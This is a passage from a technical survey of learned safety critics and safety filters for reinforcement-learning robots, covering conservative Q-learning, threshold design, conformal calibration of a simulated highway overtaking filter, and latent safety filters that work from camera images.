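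The table gives the settings for five tasks and the number of steps of warning they allow before a failure that is certain to happen. The last column gives the share of violations that happened with the backup policy already in control. The backup policy planned with a learned model of the robot's motion in the first four tasks, but not in the fifth, which used the physical robot.

| Task | γ | Threshold | Steps of warning | Violations under the backup policy |
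|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 86% |
| Lifting one block out of a group | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 | 98% |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 | 58% |
| Physical robot avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 | 0% |

On the physical robot, the critic failed to detect the danger every time, so a more pessimistic critic or a lower threshold could have helped. In the block-lifting task, the critic nearly always flagged the danger, but the robot still knocked something over. Either the warning came too late or the backup policy wasn't good enough. These figures can't distinguish the two, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count late warnings as failures of the backup policy.

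Recovery RL's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical robot. The earlier methods often completed about as many tasks but had many more violations.

### Conservative Q-learning

The idea of a deliberately pessimistic critic comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns only from a fixed dataset. Here the critic predicts future reward, so an optimistic error is a score that is too high. The Bellman target depends on the action the learned policy would take next, and the data may contain no example of that action. The policy is also trained to pick actions with high scores, so it drifts towards those the critic overrates, and offline training can't correct the error by trying them.

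Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the training objective. In its simplest form, the critic minimises

α × E_π[Q] + ½ × E_β[(Q − target)²]

E_π is an average over the actions the policy would choose, and E_β is an average over the actions in the data. The second term is the usual one and pulls each score towards its Bellman target. The first term lowers the scores of actions the policy favours, and α sets how strongly. If α is large enough, every score ends up at or below its true value.

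That is more pessimism than the method needs, because training the policy mostly uses the average score of its actions. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtracted a matching term for the actions in the data:

α × (E_π[Q] − E_β[Q]) + ½ × E_β[(Q − target)²]

This version guarantees only that the policy's average score is at or below its true value. Kumar and colleagues note that it may overestimate the scores of actions common in the data.

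They measured the size of the effect on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot by comparing the predicted return with the return the policy earned. The version with the data term underestimated the return by 7 to 43 points, and the simpler version by 23 to 157. A common alternative is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate. With 20 critics, this still overestimated the return by about 2,500 to 885,000 points.

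Pessimism also improved performance. On data that mixed random and expert behaviour, the hopping robot scored 110.5 with conservative Q-learning and 11.1 with the best earlier method. On data from a single policy, the gains were mostly small. Kumar and colleagues proved their bounds for tabular methods, linear models and some neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

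### Reversing the sign

For a failure probability the safe direction is up. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore reversed the sign of the penalty. Their critic minimises

α × (−E_π[Q] + E_β[Q]) + ½ × E_β[(Q − target)²]

Training now raises the scores of actions the policy favours and lowers the scores of actions that are common in the data. To see by how much, take a single state with fixed targets and let the critic set each action's score freely. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy chooses action a, and β(a) for that action's share of the data. At the minimum, the slope of the objective with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

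α × (β(a) − π(a)) + β(a) × (Q(a) − target(a)) = 0

Solving for Q(a) gives

Q(a) = target(a) + α × (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

The score is too high for actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data, and too low for actions that it chooses less often. Suppose there are two actions, α = 0.1, and the targets equal the true risks, which are invented for this example.

| | Common action | Rare action |
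|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, β | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the policy, π | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shift | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| True risk | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Learned score | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The average shift under the policy is 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × 0.20 = +0.10, so the critic is conservative on average, as intended. But a filter applies its threshold to one action at a time. With a threshold of 0.08, the penalty causes the filter to allow the action with a 10% risk (leakage) and block the one with a 2% risk (over-conservatism).

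Dropping the data term, as in Kumar and colleagues' simpler version, changes the shifts to +0.05 and +0.30. Neither action now looks safer than it is, but the average overestimate doubles to 0.20 and the filter blocks both actions. The riskier action still has the lower score, so a robot that falls back on the lowest score would again take it.

The optimism about common actions can fade over several steps, because each target includes the critic's score for the next state. If that score is 0.10 too high and γ = 0.99, the common action's total shift becomes −0.05 + 0.099 = +0.049, which is conservative. This depends on the policy also differing from the data in the next state. The average shift in a state is α times the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy differs from the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out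 that, in the original method, this shift falls to zero when the policy matches the data.

### A threshold that tightens after failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also replaced the hand-set threshold with a formula:

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − observed failure rate)

χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode, and the observed rate comes from the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and an observed rate of 0.02, ε is 0.0003. This is far stricter than the thresholds in Recovery RL. Even a failure that is certain to happen 500 steps later, at the end of an episode, would score about 0.0066 and trigger the filter.

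The threshold falls as the observed failure rate rises, and it is zero once that rate reaches χ. No action with a positive estimated risk can then pass. The threshold also starts at zero, because the algorithm initially sets the observed rate equal to χ. If χ is zero, the threshold can never rise above zero.

In principle the robot resamples until an action passes, but this could go on forever, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues stop after 100 tries. If several actions pass, the robot takes the one with the lowest score, and if none passes, it takes the lowest-scoring action it sampled. Their main description has the loop run all 100 times, which makes the threshold irrelevant because the robot takes the lowest-scoring action either way. An appendix gives 100 as a maximum, which suggests that the loop may stop early, and then the threshold does matter.

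The algorithm also uses the critic's scores when it updates the policy, to penalise changes that would raise the risk of failure. It limits how far each update can move the policy so that the old policy's failure rate remains informative about the new one's.

### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ω, the failure probability of the updated policy is no more than

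χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C/(1 − γ)²

- χ is the acceptable failure probability.
- ζ is the error in the observed failure rate, which shrinks as the number of samples N grows. Its limit is C′√log(1/ω)/N, where C′ is an unspecified constant.
- Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the extra risk of an action, compared with the policy's usual behaviour in that state.
- δ limits the size of a policy update, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
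- ε_C is the largest average change in risk, in any state, when the new policy chooses the action instead of the old one.

A more pessimistic critic has a larger Δ, which lowers the bound. But at the settings used in the experiments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × ε_C. Nobody can know ε_C before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its largest possible value, 2. To bring the bound down to χ, Δ would then have to be more than 28. The critic's scores can't exceed 1, so no real critic could satisfy this condition. The theorem shows which quantities affect the bound, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of the robots in the experiments.

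The bound also has no term for the neural network's approximation error, which is greatest early in training, when the robot most needs protection. It assumes that every action the robot takes has passed the filter, although the 100-try limit lets through some that fail. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Because Δ is an average, the bound also does not apply to individual actions like the common one in the example.

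Another theorem bounds the total number of failures, which grows only with the square root of the number of samples if χ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of training time. The proof drops the terms containing Δ and δ, which is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel the effect of policy changes, much the same condition as before.

### Fewer failures in simulation

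The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point and a car each had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. A robot arm had to push a block across a table without toppling it in one task, and without pushing it out of bounds in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, and every method started that task with a controller that could already stand. The only safety signal was whether the robot had failed.

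Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with four others: ordinary reinforcement learning, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimization (which limits expected costs at each update), and a safety critic that used 20 networks to estimate its uncertainty. They ran each method with four random seeds. One caption lists χ = 0.03 for the main results, and another lists 0.05.

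The conservative critic reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. It earned similar or better task reward than every other method, including the one with no safety constraint. Constrained policy optimization and the 20-network critic also eventually got close to zero failures per episode but took longer, so much of the conservative critic's benefit came early in training.

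Lowering the limit χ reduced failures in every task, but the task reward rose more slowly. Even with χ = 0, quite a few failures occurred, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's large errors at the start. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, giving the critic 1,000 labelled examples before training reduced failures further. This is a practical way to deal with the early errors if somebody can collect the examples safely.

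### How large should the penalty be?

Both methods come with a formula for a sufficient α, but neither formula gives a number an engineer could use directly. For conservative Q-learning, the α that guarantees a pessimistic average is proportional to

1 / (√n × D)

n is the number of data points for a state, and D is the divergence between the policy and the data there. The requirement has to hold at the worst state. If n is the same everywhere, four times as much data halves the necessary α. If the policy matches the data, D is zero and no α is large enough, because the penalty then adds nothing to cover the sampling error.

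This is awkward for a robot that learns from its own recent behaviour. D is 1 in the two-action example, but for small policy changes it is about twice the KL divergence, so an update at Bharadhwaj and colleagues' KL limit of 0.01 gives a D of about 0.02. On this formula alone, α would have to be 50 times as large as in the example. The condition they derive for their own method has the same divergence in its denominator, and its other terms increase α further.

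A larger α makes the critic overestimate risk more, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if the overestimate is large enough, no action passes the filter and the robot stops acting. Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically during training for continuous control tasks such as the hopping robot, and used fixed values for video games.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for the safety critic and found nearly the same performance, although their theory makes the size of the margin depend directly on α. This may be because the policy stayed so close to the recent data that the penalty hardly changed the order of the scores. They report no run with α = 0, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from picking the safest of up to 100 actions. An engineer who wants a margin of known size would still have to measure the finished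 critic's errors on fresh cases.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

However the critic is trained, a single threshold can make control switch repeatedly between the backup and nominal policies at the boundary of the safe region. The backup policy brings the robot just inside, then the nominal policy takes over and steers it straight back out. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which keeps Recovery RL's single threshold, describes an "adversarial phenomenon" near this boundary.

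In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) used two thresholds on a risk score to decide when a backup policy, trained beforehand in simulation, has control. The score is roughly the number of steps the backup policy would need to return to a safe set of states, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. A second critic estimates how close the system will come to failure, and the risk score jumps to its maximum if that margin is too small. The backup policy takes over when the risk rises above the upper threshold and hands back control when the risk of the nominal policy's action falls below the lower one.

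One experiment compared three settings of the entry and exit thresholds on a cart that must balance a pole while moving to different positions. With both thresholds at 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but made far too many mistakes. Entering at 70 and leaving at 30 gave the best compromise. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method that ignored safety, and made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps in its worst run.

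On a simulated drone, by contrast, equal thresholds were safest, and separate ones seemed to make the flight less stable. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be tuned for each system, as the hand-set thresholds of 2020 did, and there are now two numbers to tune instead of one.

The number of mistakes also depended heavily on the quality of the backup policy. On the cart, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four backup policies that differed only in their random seeds. With the same thresholds of 70 and 30, one led to no mistakes in three runs and the worst led to more than 25. Every mistake at this setting happened after the backup policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates diverged sharply shortly before the mistake, which suggests that the critics had been trained on little data from such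 situations. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this divergence as a further signal to switch. The margin would then widen where the critics are least reliable, whereas a lower threshold would make the cart more cautious everywhere.

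## A simulated highway overtake: when a wider margin may not be safer

Tabbara and colleagues trained five safety filters for a simulated car and used split conformal prediction to set each filter's margin. The filter with the widest margin crashed most often. The researchers partly attribute this to the wide margin, which makes the backup policy take over in situations that were rare in its training. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that this filter's training went badly.

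### The overtaking task

The task comes from *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024). A car has to overtake the car ahead while avoiding a third, oncoming car. The ten state variables are each car's speed and two position coordinates, plus the overtaking car's heading. In the version that Tabbara and colleagues used, the road is 2 units wide and ends at 20 units, and the other two cars never change speed or lane. A run counts as a violation if the overtaking car comes within 0.5 units of another car or leaves the road. It succeeds if the overtaking car passes both others and reaches the end of the road within 200 steps.

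The nominal policy drives along the middle of the road at a speed of about 2 and ignores the other cars. On its own, it had a violation in 23 of 50 runs.

The distance from failure, h, is ten times the smallest clearance from another car (beyond the 0.5 limit) or from an edge of the road. In the middle of an empty road, h is 10. A margin of 1 is a clearance of only 0.1 units, or 5% of the road's width.

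### The discounted target

Each filter has a critic and a backup policy, trained together by reinforcement learning. The critic scores each control in a given state, and training moves that score towards the discounted value that Fisac and colleagues introduced, with discount factor γ.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) interprets γ as the probability that the drive continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ, the drive stops now and only the present distance counts. A drive lasts 20 steps on average at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

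A lower γ makes training more stable but the values less accurate, so engineers usually start low and raise γ towards 1 during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects, using one setting to control how far ahead the training target extends and another to keep training stable. The target uses the worst distance observed over a random number of steps, and it includes the network's own estimate only some of the time. On humanoid robots, this method predicted falls and collisions better than the one-step target did.

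### What the margin covers

To calibrate a filter, Tabbara and colleagues took one random state from each of 10,000 recorded drives, because states from the same drive resemble one another. They ran the backup policy from each state for up to 200 steps to measure the optimistic error. At α = 0.06, the margin q is the 9,401st smallest of these errors. The backup policy takes over when the learned value is q or less.

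With 10,000 calibration states, coverage on similar states is very likely within half a percentage point of 94%, so the calibration set is large enough here.

The discount is a bigger problem, because it also applies to the achieved value. For example, if γ = 0.95, the backup policy might crash with h = −0.1 after distances of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 in the three steps before. With a weight of 0.05 on the present distance at each step, the achieved values one, two and three steps before the crash are −0.075, −0.026 and +0.045. The achieved value is therefore positive three steps before the crash, even though the crash does happen. The margin corrects the difference between the learned and achieved values, so it can't correct an error that both share.

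*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) gives a threshold that does compensate for the discount in a closely related formulation. If h never exceeds 10 and the worst moment comes within n steps, a threshold of 10 × (1 − γ^n) is high enough. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.96 for 10 steps and 8.7 for 200 steps. A threshold of 8.7 would block almost everything on this road.

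The conformal guarantee also applies only to the learned value, and so only to the decision to let the nominal policy continue. It does not guarantee that switching to the backup policy is safe. The bound can be correct even if the nominal policy was about to pass safely and the backup policy steers into a car.

### Fifty runs per filter

The table shows the results at α = 0.06. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the true violation rate, calculated from the counts by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities.

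| Controller | Margin q | Violations in 50 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy alone | none | 23 (46%) | 32–61% |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 4 (8%) | 2–19% |
| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 11 (22%) | 12–36% |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 1 (2%) | 0–11% |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 2 (4%) | 0–14% |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 3 (6%) | 1–17% |
| Ensemble of all five | one per filter | 2 (4%) | 0–14% |

All five filters did better than the nominal policy alone. Every run without a violation also finished the overtake in time, so the margins didn't leave the car stuck behind traffic. Avoiding every violation may be impossible, because some runs start with the car 0.3 units from the edge, pointing 45 degrees towards it at a speed of up to 3.

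Filters 1, 3, 4 and 5 are too close to rank. Telling a true rate of 2% from one of 4% would take about 1,100 runs of each filter. But filter 2 is probably worse than filter 3. If the two had the same true rate, a split as lopsided as 11 to 1 would occur only about 0.4% of the time, or at most 4% after allowing for the ten possible pairs of filters.

### Did the wide margin cause the crashes?

Tabbara and colleagues argue that, because the training drives switched at a threshold of zero, the backup policy was trained mostly in states where the nominal policy was about to get into trouble. With a margin of 2.37, it takes over much earlier, sometimes far from any car or edge. It had little training in such states, so its steering there may be unpredictable.

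The layout of the road makes early takeovers plausible. The oncoming car drives along a line chosen at random between 1.6 and 2 units across, and the nominal policy keeps its own car close to 1. The two cars pass safely, with h between 1 and 5 at the closest point. The value of a state can't exceed its h. If the learned value were exact, the oncoming car would never trigger a switch at a margin of 0.87, but it would trigger one in about 34% of these safe passes at a margin of 2.37.

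But unnecessary takeovers do harm only if the backup policy drives badly, and the margin partly measures how badly it drives. The margin q comes from the gap between the value the critic predicts and the value the backup policy achieves, so a poor backup policy widens it. A failed training run could therefore produce both a wide margin and many crashes, without one causing the other. The five margins and the five violation rates are in the same order, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times, but either explanation would account for it.

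Changing the margin while keeping the filter the same would separate their effects. Tabbara and colleagues tried several values of α, and Filter 2 again stood out as the weak one, which suggests that the filter explains its results more than the margin does. Violations also didn't fall steadily as the margins widened. The researchers attribute this to the shift in states and the small number of runs, but the small number of runs could explain it alone. Two batches of 50 runs of the same filter, with a true violation rate of 5%, would differ by at least two violations almost half the time.

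A better test would give filter 3 a margin of 2.37 and filter 2 a margin of 0.87, with a thousand or more runs of each. If a wider margin reduces safety, filter 3 should get worse and filter 2 should improve. Recording which policy was in control before each crash, as Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues did for their cart, would also help. Until somebody runs this test, the claim that a wider margin made the car less safe is a reasonable hypothesis with weak support.

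### When the margin changes the data

Even if the margin didn't cause these crashes, it does weaken the 94% guarantee, because the calibration states came from drives without it.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration cases and the cases met in use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose 10% of the states the car now visits are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, and the rest occur in their old proportions. The distance is then 0.1, so the guaranteed coverage drops from 94% to 84%.

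Lowering α from 0.06 to 0.01 widens the margin and adds five percentage points to the nominal coverage. If the wider margin increases the distance by more than 0.05, the guaranteed coverage goes down.

An engineer could collect new calibration states with the margin switched on, recalculate the margin and repeat until it settles, but it may never settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro study this kind of loop using L, a measure of how strongly a change in the predictor affects the data. If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite sample can guarantee both the coverage and a useful answer in every such environment. If L is below 1, this guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − L)², so it takes four times as much data at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9.

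*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar loop, in which a pedestrian reacts to how a car drives. After each round, the method recalibrates on new data and adds an allowance for how much the next policy change could alter the pedestrian's path. The method must start from a margin already known to be safe. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption for credit decisions. Its method starts from a threshold that produces no losses, such as refusing every loan, and loosens it in small steps.

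The highway filters have no such starting point. An infinite margin would put the backup policy in control all the time, and nobody has shown that this policy can drive safely from every initial state. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes another approach, which adjusts the threshold while the car drives.

### Combining the five filters

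The ensemble subtracts each filter's own margin from its learned value, which gives five lower bounds. If any bound is above zero, the nominal policy continues. Otherwise, the ensemble switches to the backup policy of the filter with the highest bound.

This rule is permissive, because a single optimistic filter is enough to keep the nominal policy in control. Each filter's bound has at most a 6% chance of being too high. The union bound adds these probabilities, so the chance that at least one of the five is too high can be as large as 5 × 6% = 30%. The ensemble's guaranteed coverage is therefore 70%, compared with 94% for each filter. The chance of an error reaches 30% only if no two filters ever err in the same state. It would be 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%, if their errors were independent, and 6% if they always erred together.

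Each filter could use α = 0.012 to get back to 94%, but that would widen all five margins and move the car further from the states used for calibration. Calibrating the ensemble as a single predictor would probably be better. The error for each calibration state would then be the difference between the value predicted by the filter with the highest bound and the value that filter's backup policy achieves. A single margin computed from these errors would also cover the choice among the filters.

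In the experiments, the ensemble did about as well as its best members despite including filter 2. The separate margins help to explain this, because they make the filters with the largest measured errors rarely determine the ensemble's decision. The margin subtracted from the learned value is 2.37 for filter 2 and only 0.87 for filter 3, so filter 2 has the higher bound only if its learned value is more than 1.5 above filter 3's.

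Tabbara and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the backup policy. Choosing again at every step led to two violations in 50 runs, and keeping the same policy until the nominal policy could resume led to three. A difference of one run is weak evidence, but they report that choosing again also did better at most other values of α. An ensemble of only filters 1 and 2 had six violations, compared with four for filter 1 alone and 11 for filter 2. Filter 3 alone had one, but that is the best of five results on a small number of runs, so it probably makes filter 3 look safer relative to the full ensemble than it is. The ensemble's practical advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which filter is best.

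### Certifying the whole system

The second stage of the method avoids most of these problems by testing complete drives. Tabbara and colleagues fix the filter and its margin, draw new starting states at random, run the whole switched system from each one and count the violations. The margin is on during these runs, so they include any shift it causes. A run counts as a violation if h reaches zero or below at any point, so discounting can't hide it.

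With k violations in N runs, they describe the probability of a safe drive by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For two violations in 50 runs, this is Beta(48, 3), which has a mean of 48/51, or 94.1%, a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and a 5th percentile of 87.9%. As with Lin and Bansal's sets, the true rate of a fixed system is one unknown number rather than a distribution, but the binomial test gives the same limit, a violation rate of at most 12.1% with 95% confidence.

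That is a weak guarantee for a car, and more runs would strengthen it. With 40 violations in 1,000 runs, the observed rate would still be 4%, but the upper limit would fall to about 5.2%. The team can't reuse the runs it used to choose α, so these have to be new.

The certificate would be just as valid for a margin picked by guesswork, so the conformal step is best seen as a way to find a promising setting. The safety claim is based on the test drives and holds only for similar starting states and for other cars that never brake or change lanes.

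Li and colleagues, who designed the overtaking task, offer a deterministic guarantee. They simulate the learned controller without disturbances, then calculate how far disturbances up to a fixed size could push the cars off that path. A starting state passes if the car still reaches its goal safely in the worst case. In the highway simulations, the learned policy succeeded from 99.24% of random states in the learned safe set and from every sampled state in the certified set. The check takes about a tenth of a second, so a car could run it while driving. It requires known equations of motion and a known limit on the disturbances, and it becomes more conservative as it covers more time steps. If small deviations can grow by 5% per step, they grow about fourfold over the 30 steps used in the highway task, but more than 17,000-fold over 200.

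## Robots that judge safety from camera images: fixed and adaptive thresholds

The highway filters received the exact position and speed of every car. A robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets has only camera images and joint sensor readings, and nobody can write a formula for how close the bag is to spilling. A latent safety filter learns a compact description of the scene and then learns a safety value from that description, so its threshold has to allow for errors in both. Some researchers calibrate the threshold before the robot starts work, and others adjust it while the robot is working.

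### A safety value learned from images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built the original version from recorded robot runs in three stages:

1. A world model learns to turn each camera image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers (544 of them for a simulated car), and to predict how an action will change it.
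2. A classifier learns from images labelled as safe or failed. Its output is positive for latent states that look safe and negative for failures, and it replaces h, the measured distance from failure.
3. Reinforcement learning finds the safety value and the backup policy from the same discounted equation as before. It practises on the world model's predictions, so this stage causes no real spills.

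The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a nominal policy trained by imitation. It also corrected a human operator steering a physical arm who would otherwise have spilled a bag of Skittles. But Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution to the equation would only protect the robot "in its representation of the world". If the world model predicts that a full bag will stay upright when it would actually tip over, the safety value will be too high.

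The value can also be wrong because of the data it was trained on, independently of any error in the world model. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) report in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that values trained only on the backup policy's behaviour are inaccurate for the nominal policy's actions, which are the ones the filter has to evaluate.

### What the compression leaves out

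The world model's encoder, which compresses images into latent states, may drop a detail that matters for safety if that detail does little to help predict the next latent state. Two scenes that differ only in that detail then get the same latent state, so the filter treats them alike.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. A block stood in a random place and was visible only in the camera image. They made 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. With an ordinary world model, the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, blocking both pushes in 484 pairs and allowing both in 116.

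They compared this design with two others. One added the safety labels to the world model's training, and the other used a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They set each filter's threshold from 598 known hazards, using the class-conditional method described earlier with a target miss rate of 2%.

| Encoder | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
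|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained on labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error. The first two missed far more of the hazards that the block caused than the third did, but made up for this by catching nearly all the collisions with walls. They also blocked about twice as many safe actions as the third, and the ball often got stuck. Without any filter, the ball reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block.

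Mootz and colleagues also calculated how over-conservative a simple filter has to be with a given latent state. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. To stop every hazard in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to block every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. This was 96–97% of safe actions for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder. The share depends on cell size, and a trained classifier can make finer distinctions, so the measure is better for comparing encoders than for predicting how many actions a real filter will block.

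All these results come from one maze and one type of world model.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can also keep the right details but predict the wrong outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden region. When the world model was used to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A safety value trained on such predictions rates the region as safe.

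Their method, UNISafe, estimates how unfamiliar each prediction is and treats the most unfamiliar ones as failures. Five or ten small neural networks, trained from different random starting points, each predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. The uncertainty u is

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero. This happens when the outcome is random but familiar. If each network predicts a different narrow distribution, u is large, which suggests that the training data contained few similar cases.

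The method then needs a limit on u. Consecutive steps of one run resemble each other, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole runs:

1. Collect N runs from the same source as the training data, but keep them out of training.
2. For each run, find the uncertainty that only a small share of its steps exceed, such as 5%.
3. Apply split conformal prediction to these N values to get the limit, u_max.

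With 100 runs and α = 0.05, u_max is the 96th smallest value. There is then at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new run from the same source exceed the limit.

This guarantee limits false alarms. It doesn't bound how many of the truly unfamiliar steps will exceed u_max, because Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of those steps. It also doesn't show that a prediction below the limit is correct.

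Finally, the method replaces the classifier's output ℓ(z) for a latent state z with

min{ℓ(z), κ × (u_max − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the prediction that led to it is too uncertain. Because the safety value is trained on this quantity, it also falls in states that lead towards unfamiliar ones, and the robot can turn back early.

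In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a region that never appeared in its data. Seo and colleagues knew the correct safe set, so they could see the effect of moving the limit away from its calibrated value.

| Uncertainty limit | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated value − 0.3 | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| Calibrated value | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Calibrated value + 0.3 | 56.1% | 1.3% |

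The calibrated limit worked well here, but a limit set somewhat too high let through more than half of the unsafe states. An engineer who doubted the calibration would do better to set the limit too low than too high.

The benefit is also larger when the training data covers less. In a second car task, the training data had 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. UNISafe marked 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% for a latent filter without the uncertainty term. With 500 random drives instead of 50, the two filters were equally accurate.

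### Pulling blocks from a tower

Seo and colleagues then had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three from 1,000 random starting positions. The table includes a filter trained with Kumar and colleagues' conservative penalty and a version of UNISafe whose uncertainty measure doesn't separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
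|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, mixed uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had the most successes and a third fewer failures than the basic latent filter. The version with mixed uncertainty failed slightly less often than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The conservative penalty did worse than the basic filter. Seo and colleagues argue that the penalty biases the values, so zero no longer marks the edge of the safe set. They had to use calibration data to choose a new threshold for it.

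Researchers replayed the commands from 50 runs in which a physical robot arm playing Jenga had collapsed the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the basic filter. The basic filter's safety values were inflated, so its threshold was set at 0.2, compared with 0.05 for UNISafe, but it still overrode only 8% of the commands, while UNISafe overrode 19%. The basic filter's errors were concentrated on unfamiliar actions, and raising the threshold by this amount for all actions was not enough to correct them. Every replay came from a failed run, so this test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player.

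The backup policy can also encounter unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues therefore have the robot stop and request human help if the backup action's uncertainty exceeds u_max. Stopping is more suitable for a robot arm beside a Jenga tower than for a car on a highway.

### Setting the distance from a pictured hazard

UNISafe's definition of failure is fixed, but users may want a robot to avoid different things at different times. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the situation to avoid, such as sweets lying in one corner of a table. A small network scores how similar the current scene is to the image, and the safety value estimates how similar the scene will become even if the backup policy keeps the similarity as low as it can.

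Conformal calibration sets how similar a scene must be to a failure image to count as unsafe. The calibration set contains pairs of images that count as showing the same failure. At least 90% of new pairs of this kind meet the threshold with α = 0.1, and at least 99% with α = 0.01. The lower α also counts less similar scenes as unsafe, so the robot keeps further away from failures. A physical arm sweeping sweets across a table stopped them further from the forbidden area at α = 0.01 than at α = 0.1.

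In a more exact test with a simulated car, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively. The calibration therefore controlled the average distance well, but the car still entered the circle in 8% to 12% of drives, even though it could have avoided the circle from every starting state.

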